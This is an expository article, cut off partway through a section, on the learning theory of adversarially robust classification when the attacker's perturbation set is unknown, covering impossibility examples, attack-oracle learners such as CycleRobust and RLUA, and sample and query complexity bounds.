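# Robust learning when the perturbation set is unknown to the learner

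## What is a perturbation set, and why might a learner not know it?

Adversarially robust learning in machine learning seeks predictors that stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Most of its theory assumes that the learner (the algorithm that turns training examples into a predictor) receives, along with its data, a fixed perturbation set, which lists the alterations an attacker may make. In many applications, though, nobody can write this set down. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) therefore asked whether a learner can do without it, and what kind of access to the attacker could replace it. The answers depend on the form of access and the set of predictors under study. In some cases learning takes few resources, and in others it is impossible.

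### Attacks at test time and the robust risk

The learner trains on examples and labels that the attacker has not altered, and the attacker changes inputs only once the predictor is in use. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives two familiar examples: imperceptible noise that makes an image classifier misclassify a picture, and small stickers on a traffic sign that fool a self-driving car.

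Suppose each input has one of two labels, 0 or 1. A perturbation set U is a rule that assigns to each input x a set U(x) of inputs that an attacker may submit in its place. The attacker may also leave x unchanged, so U(x) includes x. Some papers call U a "perturbation type" or "perturbation map". In work on images, the most common choice for U(x) is the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around x, which contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most r.

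Ordinary learning theory judges a predictor h by its error rate, the probability that h mislabels a random example (x, y) from an unknown distribution D. Robust learning replaces the error rate with the robust risk:

R(h; U) = probability, over a random example (x, y) from D, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

Robust risk counts an example as an error if the classifier mislabels any z in U(x). Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 clean photographs, but 60 of the 100 have at least one allowed alteration that it mislabels. Its error rate is 0.05 and its robust risk is 0.6. The two are equal if U(x) contains only x.

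The formula averages a worst case over random examples. An example is drawn at random, and then the attacker, who knows h, picks the most damaging z in U(x). The formula also assumes that every z in U(x) should receive the same label as the original x. If the set around a photograph of a cat were large enough to include photographs of dogs, the formula would count correct answers as errors, so a large U is not automatically a safe choice. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) cites earlier findings that training for an unsuitable perturbation set easily lowers accuracy.

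Practitioners describe what an attacker can do in a threat model, and a perturbation set U expresses those capabilities mathematically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge in the threat model. The robust risk makes assumptions about both that favour the attacker, since any wrong label counts as a success and the attacker sees the predictor. The capabilities must be limited, because an attacker without limits could replace the image or flip bits in the model's memory. A claim of robustness with no stated limits is either trivially false or impossible to refute.

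### Learnability, VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

A learner receives m independent examples from D and returns a predictor. Theorists compare its robust risk with that of the predictors in a hypothesis class H, a set fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a certain architecture. In the realizable setting, some predictor in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must reach a robust risk of at most ε. In the agnostic setting, H may contain no such predictor, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. Both definitions allow the learner to fail with a small probability δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for given ε and δ, whatever the distribution. If the learner can also query an attack procedure, the oracle complexity is the number of queries that suffices.

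In ordinary learning, without an attacker, a hypothesis class H is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the standard measure of how rich a class is, defined as the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For example, the class of thresholds on a line has VC dimension 1. The hypothesis with threshold t outputs 1 for every x ≤ t and 0 for every larger x. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of it t lies, but two points cannot receive all four combinations of labels, because no threshold gives 0 to the left point and 1 to the right one.

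The dual VC dimension, d*, is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every pattern of outputs occurs at some input. It swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses in the ordinary VC dimension, d. It is always below 2^(d+1), and for many natural classes, including linear predictors, it equals d or is polynomially related to it.

The Littlestone dimension, lit, applies to a harder setting with no distribution over inputs. An adversary presents inputs one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the adversary then reveals the true one. The only constraint is that some hypothesis in H must agree with all the revealed labels. The dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. It can also be defined using binary trees with an input at each node and the labels 0 and 1 on the two branches below it. Equivalently, lit is the depth of the deepest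 such tree in which every path from the root down agrees with some hypothesis in H. The adversary can walk down this tree, contradicting the learner at each node. The best learner keeps the hypotheses that agree with the labels so far and predicts the label whose supporters among them have the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one.

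The adversary can force a mistake in every round when the class consists of thresholds. They keep an interval of values of t that agree with every label so far, starting with 0 to 1, and present its midpoint. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary declares the label to be 1 and keeps the upper half of the interval. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary declares the label to be 0 and keeps the lower half. Some threshold always agrees with all the labels, so this can continue forever. The Littlestone dimension of this class is therefore infinite, although its VC dimension is 1. If H contained only 1,024 thresholds, the halving would stop after 10 mistakes, so the number of mistakes is unlimited because the line has unlimited precision.

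Thresholds are also the typical reason a class has infinite Littlestone dimension. The threshold dimension of a class is the largest k for which some k inputs can be ordered so that, for each i from 1 to k, some hypothesis in the class outputs 1 on exactly the first i of them. It is infinite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) extends the mistake game to altered inputs, first for a known U. The adversary shows an altered input z, the learner labels it, and the adversary then reveals an original x, with z in U(x), and its label. The best achievable number of mistakes again equals the depth of a tree, whose nodes now hold pairs of originals with overlapping perturbation sets. For thresholds, the number of mistakes is still unbounded even though the learner knows U. If every point can move by up to r, the adversary can show z and then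 reveal either z − r with label 1 or z + r with label 0 as the original, which reproduces the earlier game at the point z.

When examples are random instead of adversarial, learning with a known U is much easier. The natural method is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which returns the hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training, the main practical defence, approximates RERM by fitting a network to attacked versions of its training examples. But RERM can fail. Montasser's thesis describes a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can robustly learn if its output must belong to H. Improper learners, which may return a predictor outside H, such as a majority vote over several of its members, can learn every class of finite VC dimension when U is known. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026)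 and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) reduced the number of examples they need to a linear dependence on d.

Those theorems let the learner use U in its computations. If U is unknown, the same learner has to succeed for every U that might be the true one. Lechner and colleagues describe what the learner knows about U with a candidate family, a collection of perturbation sets that is certain to contain the true one. A family with one member corresponds to the classical theory, the family of all perturbation sets to complete ignorance, and the families in between to partial knowledge.

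### Why norm balls stand in for the real set

The perturbation sets people care about contain the "natural" or imperceptible changes. Montasser and colleagues attribute the use of simpler sets partly to training procedures, which need an explicit U and often have one built in. Randomized smoothing, for instance, labels an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it, with noise chosen to suit a particular norm. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) first describes an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural input, but then uses the most popular alternative, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, because human perception is hard to define rigorously.

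Researchers have good reasons for this habit. A norm ball gives a precise quantity that anyone can, in principle, compute. Carlini and colleagues call the ball "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but think a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise treat robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient, and say it allowed researchers to compare defences on equal terms. They add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

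However, the ℓp ball is a poor model of what a person would notice, because it excludes some changes that are barely visible and includes others that are obvious. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet in most images the shift changes so many pixel values that the copy is far from the original in every ℓp norm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this example. It also reproduces a set of images that are all the same distance from an original, though some look barely different and others are grossly distorted. A larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because a ball big enough to include the shifted photograph also includes the distorted ones.

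Experiments with human viewers support this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm, for any p from 0 to infinity, matched people's sense of a small change. Earth mover's distance, a structural similarity index and distances inside a deep network did no better, and the closest match of all was p = 3. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers recognised altered images more than half the time once the radius reached 4/255 of the pixel range, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Rando and colleagues use a radius of 8/255 to illustrate the field's simple early threat models.

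Even a better distance measure may not capture the unnoticeable changes, because there may be no single set of them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether a person notices a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one, so a hurried viewer and a suspicious one give different sets U(x) for the same image. Not everyone accepts unnoticeability as the right criterion, either. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) rejects it because, if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for humans, since a change that alters what a person sees is by definition perceptible.

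Real attackers may not care about stealth. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can try to get past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since the audience will tolerate it. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would be strictly limited to indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. The true U in such settings depends on the attacker's goals and tools, and the defender may know neither. Even a defender who is sure that the set is a norm ball may not know which norm or radius.

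### Two worlds with the same clean data

If the learner does not know U, can it make up for this with more clean examples? A small example shows that it cannot. Half of the time nature produces the input −3 with label 1, and half of the time the input 3 with label 0. The hypotheses are the thresholds from above. There are two possible worlds:

- In world A the attacker can move the left point by up to 5, anywhere from −8 to 2, and cannot move the right point.
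- In world B the attacker can move the right point by up to 5, anywhere from −2 to 8, and cannot move the left point.

Both worlds are realizable, because a threshold of 2.5 has zero robust risk in A and a threshold of −2.5 has zero robust risk in B.

| Threshold t | Error rate on clean data | Robust risk in A | Robust risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

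In world A, the input 0 can only be a displaced −3, so its correct label is 1. In world B, it can only be a displaced 3, so its correct label is 0. A predictor has to give 0 a single label. If it outputs 0, the attacker in world A can cause an error whenever the left point is drawn, which is half the time. If it outputs 1, the attacker in world B can do the same with the right point. Every predictor therefore has a robust risk of at least 0.5 in one of the two worlds.

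The clean data cannot help the learner choose, because they have the same distribution in both worlds, and more examples only repeat the same two points. Randomizing does not help either. If the learner's output assigns label 1 to the point 0 with probability p, then the learner fails in B with probability at least p and in A with probability at least 1 − p, and one of these numbers is at least a half. The argument does not depend on the hypotheses being thresholds, so improper learners fail too. It also holds if the learner is told that A and B are the only possibilities.

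Caution fails as well, since the middle threshold, which stays as far as possible from both points, is the only one in the table that does badly in both worlds. Preparing for the union of the two perturbation sets doesn't help either, because either point can then be moved anywhere between −2 and 2, and no predictor has a robust risk below 0.5 against that union.

Lechner and colleagues proved the impossibility using the same two points but different radii. In one world, points at or to the left of zero can move within an interval of radius 4, and points to the right of zero can move within an interval of radius 2. In the other world, the radii are swapped. Because the intervals exclude their end points, each world has exactly one perfect threshold. The result is a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can learn robustly from clean examples alone, even in the realizable setting. The impossibility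 arises because the two worlds require different labels for some reachable inputs. If the required labels always matched, one predictor could work in both worlds, and the learner would not need to tell them apart.

The learner therefore needs either some further source of information or an easier task. The literature offers five main remedies, and each of them resolves the example:

- Queries to an attack procedure. A perfect attack oracle takes a predictor and a labelled example, and either certifies the predictor there or returns a perturbation that it gets wrong. Asked about the threshold 0 and the point −3, it returns an input between 0 and 2 in world A and a certificate in world B.
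- Prior knowledge, in the form of a smaller candidate family. If the learner knows that both points can move equally far, and that some threshold has zero robust risk, then the distance must be less than 3, and the threshold 0 is perfect whatever the exact distance is.
- Abstention, the option to give no label. A predictor that outputs 1 below −2, outputs 0 above 2 and abstains between them never gives a wrong label in either world, and it still labels both clean points.
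- Observed attacks. The learner puts the threshold 0 into use and waits. If an attacker gets the input 1 past it, and the true label later turns out to be 1, the world is A. Real attackers are often imperfect, meaning that they miss perturbations which would have succeeded, so a quiet period proves less than a certificate would.
- Data about perturbations, such as pairs of original and altered inputs. One record of −3 turning into 1 would settle the matter. For images, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes to fit a generative model to altered data and to use the set it defines for training and evaluation.

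## Which classes can be learned by querying a perfect attacker?

If clean examples do not determine which inputs an attacker can reach, the learner can query the perfect attack oracle of Montasser and colleagues. Given a predictor f and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle either certifies that f outputs y on every z in U(x) or returns some z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y. The learner may query any predictor on any labelled example, including those outside its training set.

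A certificate confirms that the predictor is correct on every point in U(x), even when U(x) is infinite, but it doesn't list those points. A counterexample reveals a single point of U(x), whose correct label is y. The learner can't choose which counterexample it gets. "Perfect" means only that the oracle finds a mistake whenever one exists, so it may always return the least informative one.

In the two-world example, one query about the threshold 0 at the point −3 was enough, but the learner has to choose its query with some care. A query about the threshold 2.5 at the same point returns a certificate in both worlds, because the attacker in world A can push the point only as far as 2 and the attacker in world B cannot move it. The learner therefore can't tell from the answer which world it is in.

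Lechner and colleagues use a slightly different oracle, which searches for a z that f labels differently from x, so it does not need the label y. The two oracles agree whenever f labels x correctly, which the learner can check without an oracle.

In this model, the learner does not know the set U, but Montasser and colleagues point out that whoever programs a perfect attack oracle must specify U inside it, and that finding a mistake is generally intractable even for simple sets. The model still lets one team write the attack code without knowing the hypothesis class while another writes the learning algorithm without knowing U.

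### CycleRobust

The simplest algorithm for this model is CycleRobust. It needs an online learner, which is an algorithm for the mistake game described earlier, and this learner must be conservative, meaning that it changes its predictor only after a mistake. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the predictor that the online learner outputs before it has seen anything.
2. Go through the training examples in order, and ask the oracle about the current predictor at each one.
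3. If the oracle returns a counterexample z for the example (x, y), give the online learner the input z with the label y. Continue to the next example with the updated predictor.
4. At the end of the pass, start again from the first example if the pass contained any correction. If it contained none, output the predictor.

Suppose that H contains eight thresholds, at −3.5, −2.5, …, 3.5, and that the training set contains two points, −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0. The online learner keeps the thresholds that agree with every correction so far and labels each input by a majority vote among them, with ties going to 1. Its starting predictor therefore equals the threshold at 0.5.

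In world A, the attacker can move the left point as far as 2, so the oracle finds a mistake between 0.5 and 2. Say it returns 1. The correction "1 has label 1" rules out every threshold below 1 and leaves 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, whose vote equals the threshold 2.5. The oracle certifies this predictor at the right point, and the second pass finds no mistakes. In world B, the oracle certifies the starting predictor at −3 but finds a mistake at the right point, say −1. The correction "−1 has label 0" leaves −3.5, −2.5 and −1.5, whose vote equals the threshold −2.5, and the second pass again finds no mistakes. CycleRobust finds a perfect predictor with four queries in each world, without using the fact that A and B were the candidates.

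The learner's steps depend on which points the oracle returns. If it had returned 2 instead of 1 in world A, the thresholds 2.5 and 3.5 would have remained, and the tie rule would have selected 3.5. That predictor mislabels the right-hand point even when it is unperturbed, so the oracle would have returned 3, and the second correction would have left only 2.5.

The procedure stops after at most lit + 1 passes. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis h* in H has zero robust risk, so with probability one it labels every reachable version of every training example correctly. All the corrections that the online learner receives therefore agree with h*. Each correction also marks a mistake by the current predictor, and the best online learner makes at most lit mistakes when the labels agree with a hypothesis in H. Every pass except the last contains at least one correction, which gives the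 bound.

Each pass over m training examples takes m queries. With 100 examples and lit = 10, the learner needs at most ten passes with mistakes and one clean pass, or 1,100 queries in total. (Montasser and colleagues give the bound as m times lit, which leaves out the final clean pass.) The total reaches 1,100 only if each of the first ten passes has exactly one mistake. If all ten mistakes came in the first pass, 200 queries would be enough. An eleventh mistake would prove that no hypothesis in H is robust on all 100 examples, so the learner could stop and report that the realizability assumption had failed.

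This count does not depend on the size of U, because each correction uses up one of the learner's lit possible mistakes, whether the attacker has two perturbations to choose from or infinitely many.

CycleRobust resembles adversarial training, which also accesses U only through attack code. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that adversarial training had no formal guarantee of robustness on new examples, and that deep networks trained this way often fail against fresh attacks from the same program used in training. CycleRobust has such a guarantee, but it requires an online learner with a finite mistake bound. The standard one has to compare Littlestone dimensions at every prediction, which is seldom practical.

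### Why robustness on the sample carries over to new examples

When CycleRobust stops, its predictor makes no robust errors on the training sample. Because the predictor also depends on only a small number of examples, its robust risk is guaranteed to be low. The failures of RERM show that having no robust errors on the training sample is not enough by itself.

A training example is "corrected" if the oracle ever returned a counterexample for it. At most lit examples are corrected. Deleting some or all of the uncorrected examples and rerunning CycleRobust gives the same final predictor. The deleted examples had only ever received certificates, which a conservative learner ignores, so the same corrections occur in the same order. Learning theorists call this a stable compression scheme, meaning that a few examples determine the output and removing any of the others doesn't change it.

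Montasser and colleagues assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. The argument requires this because, if answers were random or depended on earlier queries, deleting a query could change the later counterexamples.

The case of lit = 10 and 400 examples, divided into 20 blocks of 20, shows how stability limits the robust risk. At most ten examples are corrected, so they lie in at most ten blocks. Ten blocks, holding 200 examples, therefore produce the final predictor by themselves. The predictor is robustly correct on the other 200 examples, which had no influence on it and so work like a test set.

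Nobody knows in advance which ten blocks will matter, so the calculation must allow for all 184,756 ways to choose ten blocks out of 20. For any one choice, a predictor with a robust risk above 0.1 has probability at most 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, of making no errors on 200 independent test examples. Multiplying the two numbers shows that, with 400 examples, the chance that CycleRobust returns a predictor with a robust risk above 0.1 is at most about 1 in 7,600.

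With only 100 examples, the guarantee is much weaker. The same calculation, now with 50 test examples, shows only that the robust risk is below 0.27 with 95% confidence.

For general values, let k = lit. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks out of 2k, and a predictor with robust risk above ε survives m/2 test examples with probability at most e^(−εm/2). The probability of failure is therefore below 4^k · e^(−εm/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives a sample complexity of order

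(lit + log(1/δ)) / ε,

and the oracle complexity is of order lit times that number. Both hold for every perturbation set, as long as some hypothesis in H is perfectly robust.

Without stability, the calculation would have to allow for roughly 10^26 ordered selections of ten examples from the 400, instead of 184,756 choices of blocks. This would add a factor of log m to the bound.

### Several attacks at once

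Defenders usually worry about more than one kind of attack, such as small pixel changes and rotations. If they have a perfect oracle for each of the sets U1, …, Uk, they can build one for the union, in which the attacker may use any one of the k attacks on a given input. The combined oracle calls the k oracles in a fixed order and returns the first counterexample it finds. If all k oracles certify the predictor, it is robust against the union, and the combined oracle certifies it too.

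Each query now takes up to k calls, so the 1,100 queries above would become at most 3,300 calls for three attacks. The number of training examples in the guarantee and the number of corrections don't change, because CycleRobust works for any perturbation set, including the union. To add an attack, the defender writes an oracle for it without changing the learning algorithm.

The union does not cover an attacker who combines attacks, for instance by rotating a picture and then changing its pixels, since the result may lie in none of the separate sets. Some hypothesis must also be robust against all the attacks together, and the union of worlds A and B fails this condition. After the correction "1 has label 1", CycleRobust's predictor is the threshold 2.5. The combined oracle can then move the right point to 0 and return it with the label 0, and no threshold satisfies both corrections. Without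 a robust hypothesis, the learner needs agnostic methods, which have separate bounds.

### A lower bound from chains of thresholds

Montasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the Littlestone dimension. Their construction extends the two-world example to many worlds.

A hypothesis class with threshold dimension k contains a chain of inputs x1, …, xk and hypotheses h1, …, hk, where hi outputs 1 on exactly the first i inputs. The data distribution produces x1 with label 1 half of the time and xk with label 0 half of the time. For each i from 1 to k − 1 there is a perturbation set in which the attacker can move x1 to any of the first i inputs and xk to any of the others. For k = 5 the four sets are:

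| Perturbation set | Inputs reachable from x1 (label 1) | Inputs reachable from x5 (label 0) | Labels required on x1, …, x5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | x1 | x2, x3, x4, x5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| i = 2 | x1, x2 | x3, x4, x5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| i = 3 | x1, x2, x3 | x4, x5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| i = 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | x5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Under each set, the hypothesis hi has zero robust risk. A predictor that mislabels even one of the five inputs has a robust risk of at least 0.5, because the attacker can reach that input from one of the two originals. The learner therefore has to find i exactly. As in the two-world example, even knowing the whole distribution of clean data would not help, so the learner must get all its information about i from the oracle.

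Now suppose the oracle returns the mistake closest to the original point. Say the learner asks about a predictor at x1, and the first input it mislabels, counting from x1, is x3. If the attacker can reach x3, the oracle returns it. Otherwise the attacker cannot reach anything beyond x3 either, so the oracle returns a certificate. The learner therefore finds out only whether i is at least 3. Queries about xk work the same way from the other end, and queries about other inputs are useless because the attacker's options there are the same under all the sets.

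Montasser and colleagues choose i at random and show that a query leaves, on average, at least a quarter of the sets that were still possible before it. From this they conclude that the learner needs at least

log2(Tdim − 1) / 2

queries, where Tdim is the threshold dimension. A class of 1,025 thresholds gives 1,024 perturbation sets, so the bound is 5 queries. The best online learner for the same class makes at most 10 mistakes. A direct count closes this gap: nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations, so with nine queries the learner must fail for at least half of the 1,024 sets. Ten queries are enough to find i by repeated halving.

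The result relies on an unhelpful oracle. If the oracle returned the mistake furthest from the original, a single query would be enough. The learner could query the predictor that always outputs 0 at x1, and the oracle would return xi, which reveals the answer. But the definition of a perfect attack oracle allows either behaviour, and a learner that doesn't control the attack code must allow for the less helpful one.

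For thresholds, then, the number of queries must grow in proportion to lit. For other classes the proven bound is far weaker. In general, Tdim is at least log2 of lit, rounded down, so the theorem shows only that on the order of log log lit queries are needed. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of one million, that is three queries. In their summary table, Montasser and colleagues list a lower bound of order lit without mentioning that they prove it only for thresholds. They leave open whether every class needs on the order of lit queries or whether some other quantity determines the number.

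### Finite Littlestone dimension as the dividing line

The general bound is weak, but it settles which classes are learnable. Montasser and colleagues conclude that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. If the dimension is finite, CycleRobust succeeds with a bounded number of examples and queries. If it is infinite, the class contains threshold chains of every length, and for any proposed number of queries, a long enough chain requires more.

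This dimension comes from a game against an adversary, but it also governs this problem, where examples are drawn at random, because the counterexamples are not random. The oracle sees the learner's current predictor and may pick whichever mistake helps the learner least, just as the adversary does in the mistake game.

When the learner knows U, a finite VC dimension d is enough, and Hanneke and Shaeiri need only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as in ordinary learning without an attacker. (For a particular U, even some classes of infinite VC dimension are learnable.) The difference between the two conditions takes in some of the most familiar classes:

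| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Learnable for every known U? | Learnable for unknown U with a perfect oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors that output 1 on at most three inputs | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,025 thresholds | 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| All thresholds on the real line | 1 | Infinite | Yes | No |
| All linear predictors in the plane | 3 | Infinite | Yes | No |

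Thresholds on the real line show what goes wrong. Lechner and colleagues again use the points −3 and 3, and let the attacker move points on the left by less than a and points on the right by less than b, where a and b are unknown. When a + b = 6, the two reachable intervals meet at a single point, and only the threshold at that point is perfect. The learner can search for it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. After 20 queries, that interval has shrunk from length 6 to about 0.000006.

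Such a small error would hardly matter in ordinary learning, because random inputs would almost never fall into the gap, but here the attacker can aim for it. Unless the learner finds the boundary exactly, a gap of mislabeled inputs remains, the attacker can move one of the two original points into it, and the robust risk is still at least 0.5. No finite number of queries closes the gap for every possible boundary. Lechner and colleagues use this to show that a class of VC dimension 1 can be unlearnable even when the learner has a perfect oracle and knows that U has this simple form with just two unknown numbers.

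The lower bound on queries holds even for learners that know the distribution completely, so more data would not help in any of these cases. Montasser and colleagues have a second algorithm whose sample complexity depends only on the VC dimension and its dual, not on the Littlestone dimension, although its query count still depends on the Littlestone dimension. The impossibility result for real-valued thresholds assumes numbers of unlimited precision. Some algorithms for linear predictors avoid this assumption by taking the number of bits in the input into account.

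## How many examples and queries does this take?

CycleRobust needs on the order of lit/ε examples, whereas a learner that knows U needs only about d/ε. For thresholds at all 2^64 values of a 64-bit number, for example, the Littlestone dimension lit is 64 and the VC dimension d is 1. In 2021, the only known way to remove lit from the number of examples required an enormous number of queries. Two papers from August and September 2026 study the case where U is known, but their method also works with an attack oracle and needs far fewer queries.

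### RLUA: fewer examples, many more queries

The second algorithm of Montasser and colleagues, RLUA ("Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries"), adapts a learner from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). The older learner used a known U to run RERM and to list the altered versions of the training examples. RLUA does both with oracle queries.

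Replacing RERM is easy in the realizable setting. RERM then only has to return a predictor with no robust errors on the examples it receives, and CycleRobust does exactly that. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run CycleRobust on every set of n training examples, for a suitable small n, and keep all the resulting predictors as a pool.
2. For each training example, find a finite list of perturbations that represents everything the attacker can do to it, as far as the pool is concerned.
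3. Combine predictors from the pool by boosting, a standard method that concentrates on the cases earlier predictors got wrong.
4. Pick a small random selection of these predictors and output their majority vote, repeating the selection if the vote makes an error on the list.

The second step uses a procedure called the Discretizer. It treats two perturbations of an example as interchangeable if every predictor in the pool gives them the same label. To find a new kind of perturbation, it queries the oracle with an artificial predictor that gives the correct label y to perturbations of every kind found so far and the wrong label to all others. The oracle must then return a perturbation of a new kind or certify that none are left.

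Suppose the pool consists of the thresholds −1, 0.5 and 2, and the example is −3 with label 1 in world A, where the attacker can move it anywhere from −8 to 2. The three thresholds cut the line into four pieces. The Discretizer starts with the piece that contains −3. Its first query might return 0, from the piece between −1 and 0.5, and its second might return 1, from the piece between 0.5 and 2. The third query returns a certificate, because the attacker cannot get beyond 2. Any vote of pool members that is correct on −3, 0 and 1 is then correct on every point the attacker can reach.

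Boosting then gives each listed perturbation a weight. In each round, the learner draws n perturbations according to their weights, replaces each with its original training example, and looks up the predictor that CycleRobust produced from those originals. This predictor is correct on every perturbation of the originals, including the ones drawn. If n is large enough, the predictor has a positive chance of being wrong on less than a third of the total weight, and the learner can redraw until this happens. The learner then lowers the weights of the perturbations that the predictor labelled correctly and starts the next round. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, for every listed perturbation, at least five ninths of the chosen predictors are correct. This margin over one half allows the random thinning in the last step.

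The guarantee on new examples comes from compression, as it does for CycleRobust. Replacing the perturbations with their original examples matters for this guarantee because the originals are independent random draws, while the perturbations were chosen by the oracle.

The costs depend on the class of predictors that CycleRobust may return, which can be richer than H. Consider the predictors on the natural numbers that output 1 on exactly one number. An online learner that starts by always predicting 0 makes at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals the number. But "always 0" is not in the class. A learner confined to the class must output 1 somewhere, and the adversary can present that number with label 0, round after round. (This also qualifies a remark by Montasser and colleagues that an oracle for CycleRobust need only accept predictors from H. That holds only if the online learner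 stays inside H.)

The standard online learner can also use predictors outside H. In *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) noted that nobody knew whether these predictors had a bounded VC dimension. They replaced it with a learner that makes at most a constant times lit mistakes and predicts with majority votes of about d* members of H. The class of such votes has VC dimension v at most of order d·d*·log d* and dual VC dimension v* at most of order d*·log d*.

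RLUA uses an n proportional to v, and its final vote has about v* members, so about v·v* training examples determine the output. The number of examples it needs is therefore of order d·(d*)²/ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. But the number of queries is of order

2^(d²·(d*)²) · lit,

with further logarithmic factors in the exponent. The pool alone is enormous. With 100 training examples and n = 10, the first step runs CycleRobust about 17 trillion times. To keep this exponential factor from growing as ε shrinks, Montasser and colleagues run RLUA only until it reaches a robust risk of 1/3, and then boost a second time, now over whole training examples.

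RLUA also requires more of the oracle. The Discretizer's artificial predictors are lookup tables built from the labels of the whole pool, so the attack code must handle arbitrary functions. Attack programs for neural networks usually follow the network's gradients, which a lookup table does not have.

### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

CycleRobust and RLUA both assume the realizable setting, and without that assumption CycleRobust may cycle forever. Montasser and colleagues offer two methods for the agnostic setting, but one has a weak guarantee and the other is very resource-intensive.

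The first is Weighted Majority, a classic algorithm for combining predictors. For a finite class, every hypothesis starts with weight 1. The learner goes through the training examples once and asks the oracle about the weighted vote of all hypotheses. If the oracle returns a counterexample z, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that is wrong at z by a factor η < 1.

Suppose the vote fails M times, and let OPT be the number of examples on which the best hypothesis makes a robust error. Whenever the vote fails, hypotheses with at least half of the total weight are wrong at z, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + η)/2 of its previous value. The best hypothesis loses weight at most OPT times. Its weight cannot exceed the total, so

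η^OPT ≤ |H| · ((1 + η)/2)^M.

Solving for M gives a bound of the form a·OPT + b·ln|H|. With 1,024 hypotheses and OPT = 1,000, the vote fails at most 2,433 times when η = 0.5 and at most 2,189 times when η = 0.9. Moving η closer to 1 lowers a towards 2 but increases b. The factor a never falls below 2, because half the weight is enough to make the vote wrong.

For an infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension lit, the algorithm assigns weights to a finite set of "experts" instead of to hypotheses. Each expert runs the standard online learner but reverses its prediction in up to lit rounds fixed in advance. Whatever counterexamples the oracle returns, one of the experts predicts exactly as the best hypothesis would. With lit = 10 and 100 examples, there are about 19 trillion experts, but the bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 31.

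The learner outputs one of the votes from its pass, chosen at random. With about lit/ε² examples, its robust risk is at most twice the best in H, plus ε. The theorem allows m² queries for m examples, although a single pass needs only m. The factor of 2 is a serious weakness, because a predictor that always outputs the more common label has a robust risk of at most 0.5, whatever the attacker does. Once the best robust risk in H reaches 0.25, the guarantee is no better than this.

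The second method removes this factor by reducing the problem to the realizable setting. If the best hypothesis is robust on 90 of 100 training examples, those 90 satisfy the realizability assumption. Those 90 are not known in advance, so the method runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training set and keeps the largest one on which some hypothesis is robust. It passes this subset to the realizable learner, whose output makes no more robust errors on the full sample than the best hypothesis does.

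This takes on the order of d·(d*)²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about 2^m·lit queries, where m is the number of examples. At ε = 0.1, even the simplest classes need at least on the order of 100 examples, and for m = 100 the factor 2^m is about 10^30.

### Why a vote succeeds where a single predictor fails

The 2026 improvement began with the case where U is known. A construction from the 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues shows why RERM alone can fail in that case and why voting helps.

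In one example, there are 300 points, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these points, H contains a predictor that outputs 1 everywhere except at one altered version of each chosen point. No two predictors share an exception, and H has VC dimension 1. The examples come from only 200 of the points, and the learner is not told which. The predictor whose exceptions lie around the other 100 points is perfectly robust.

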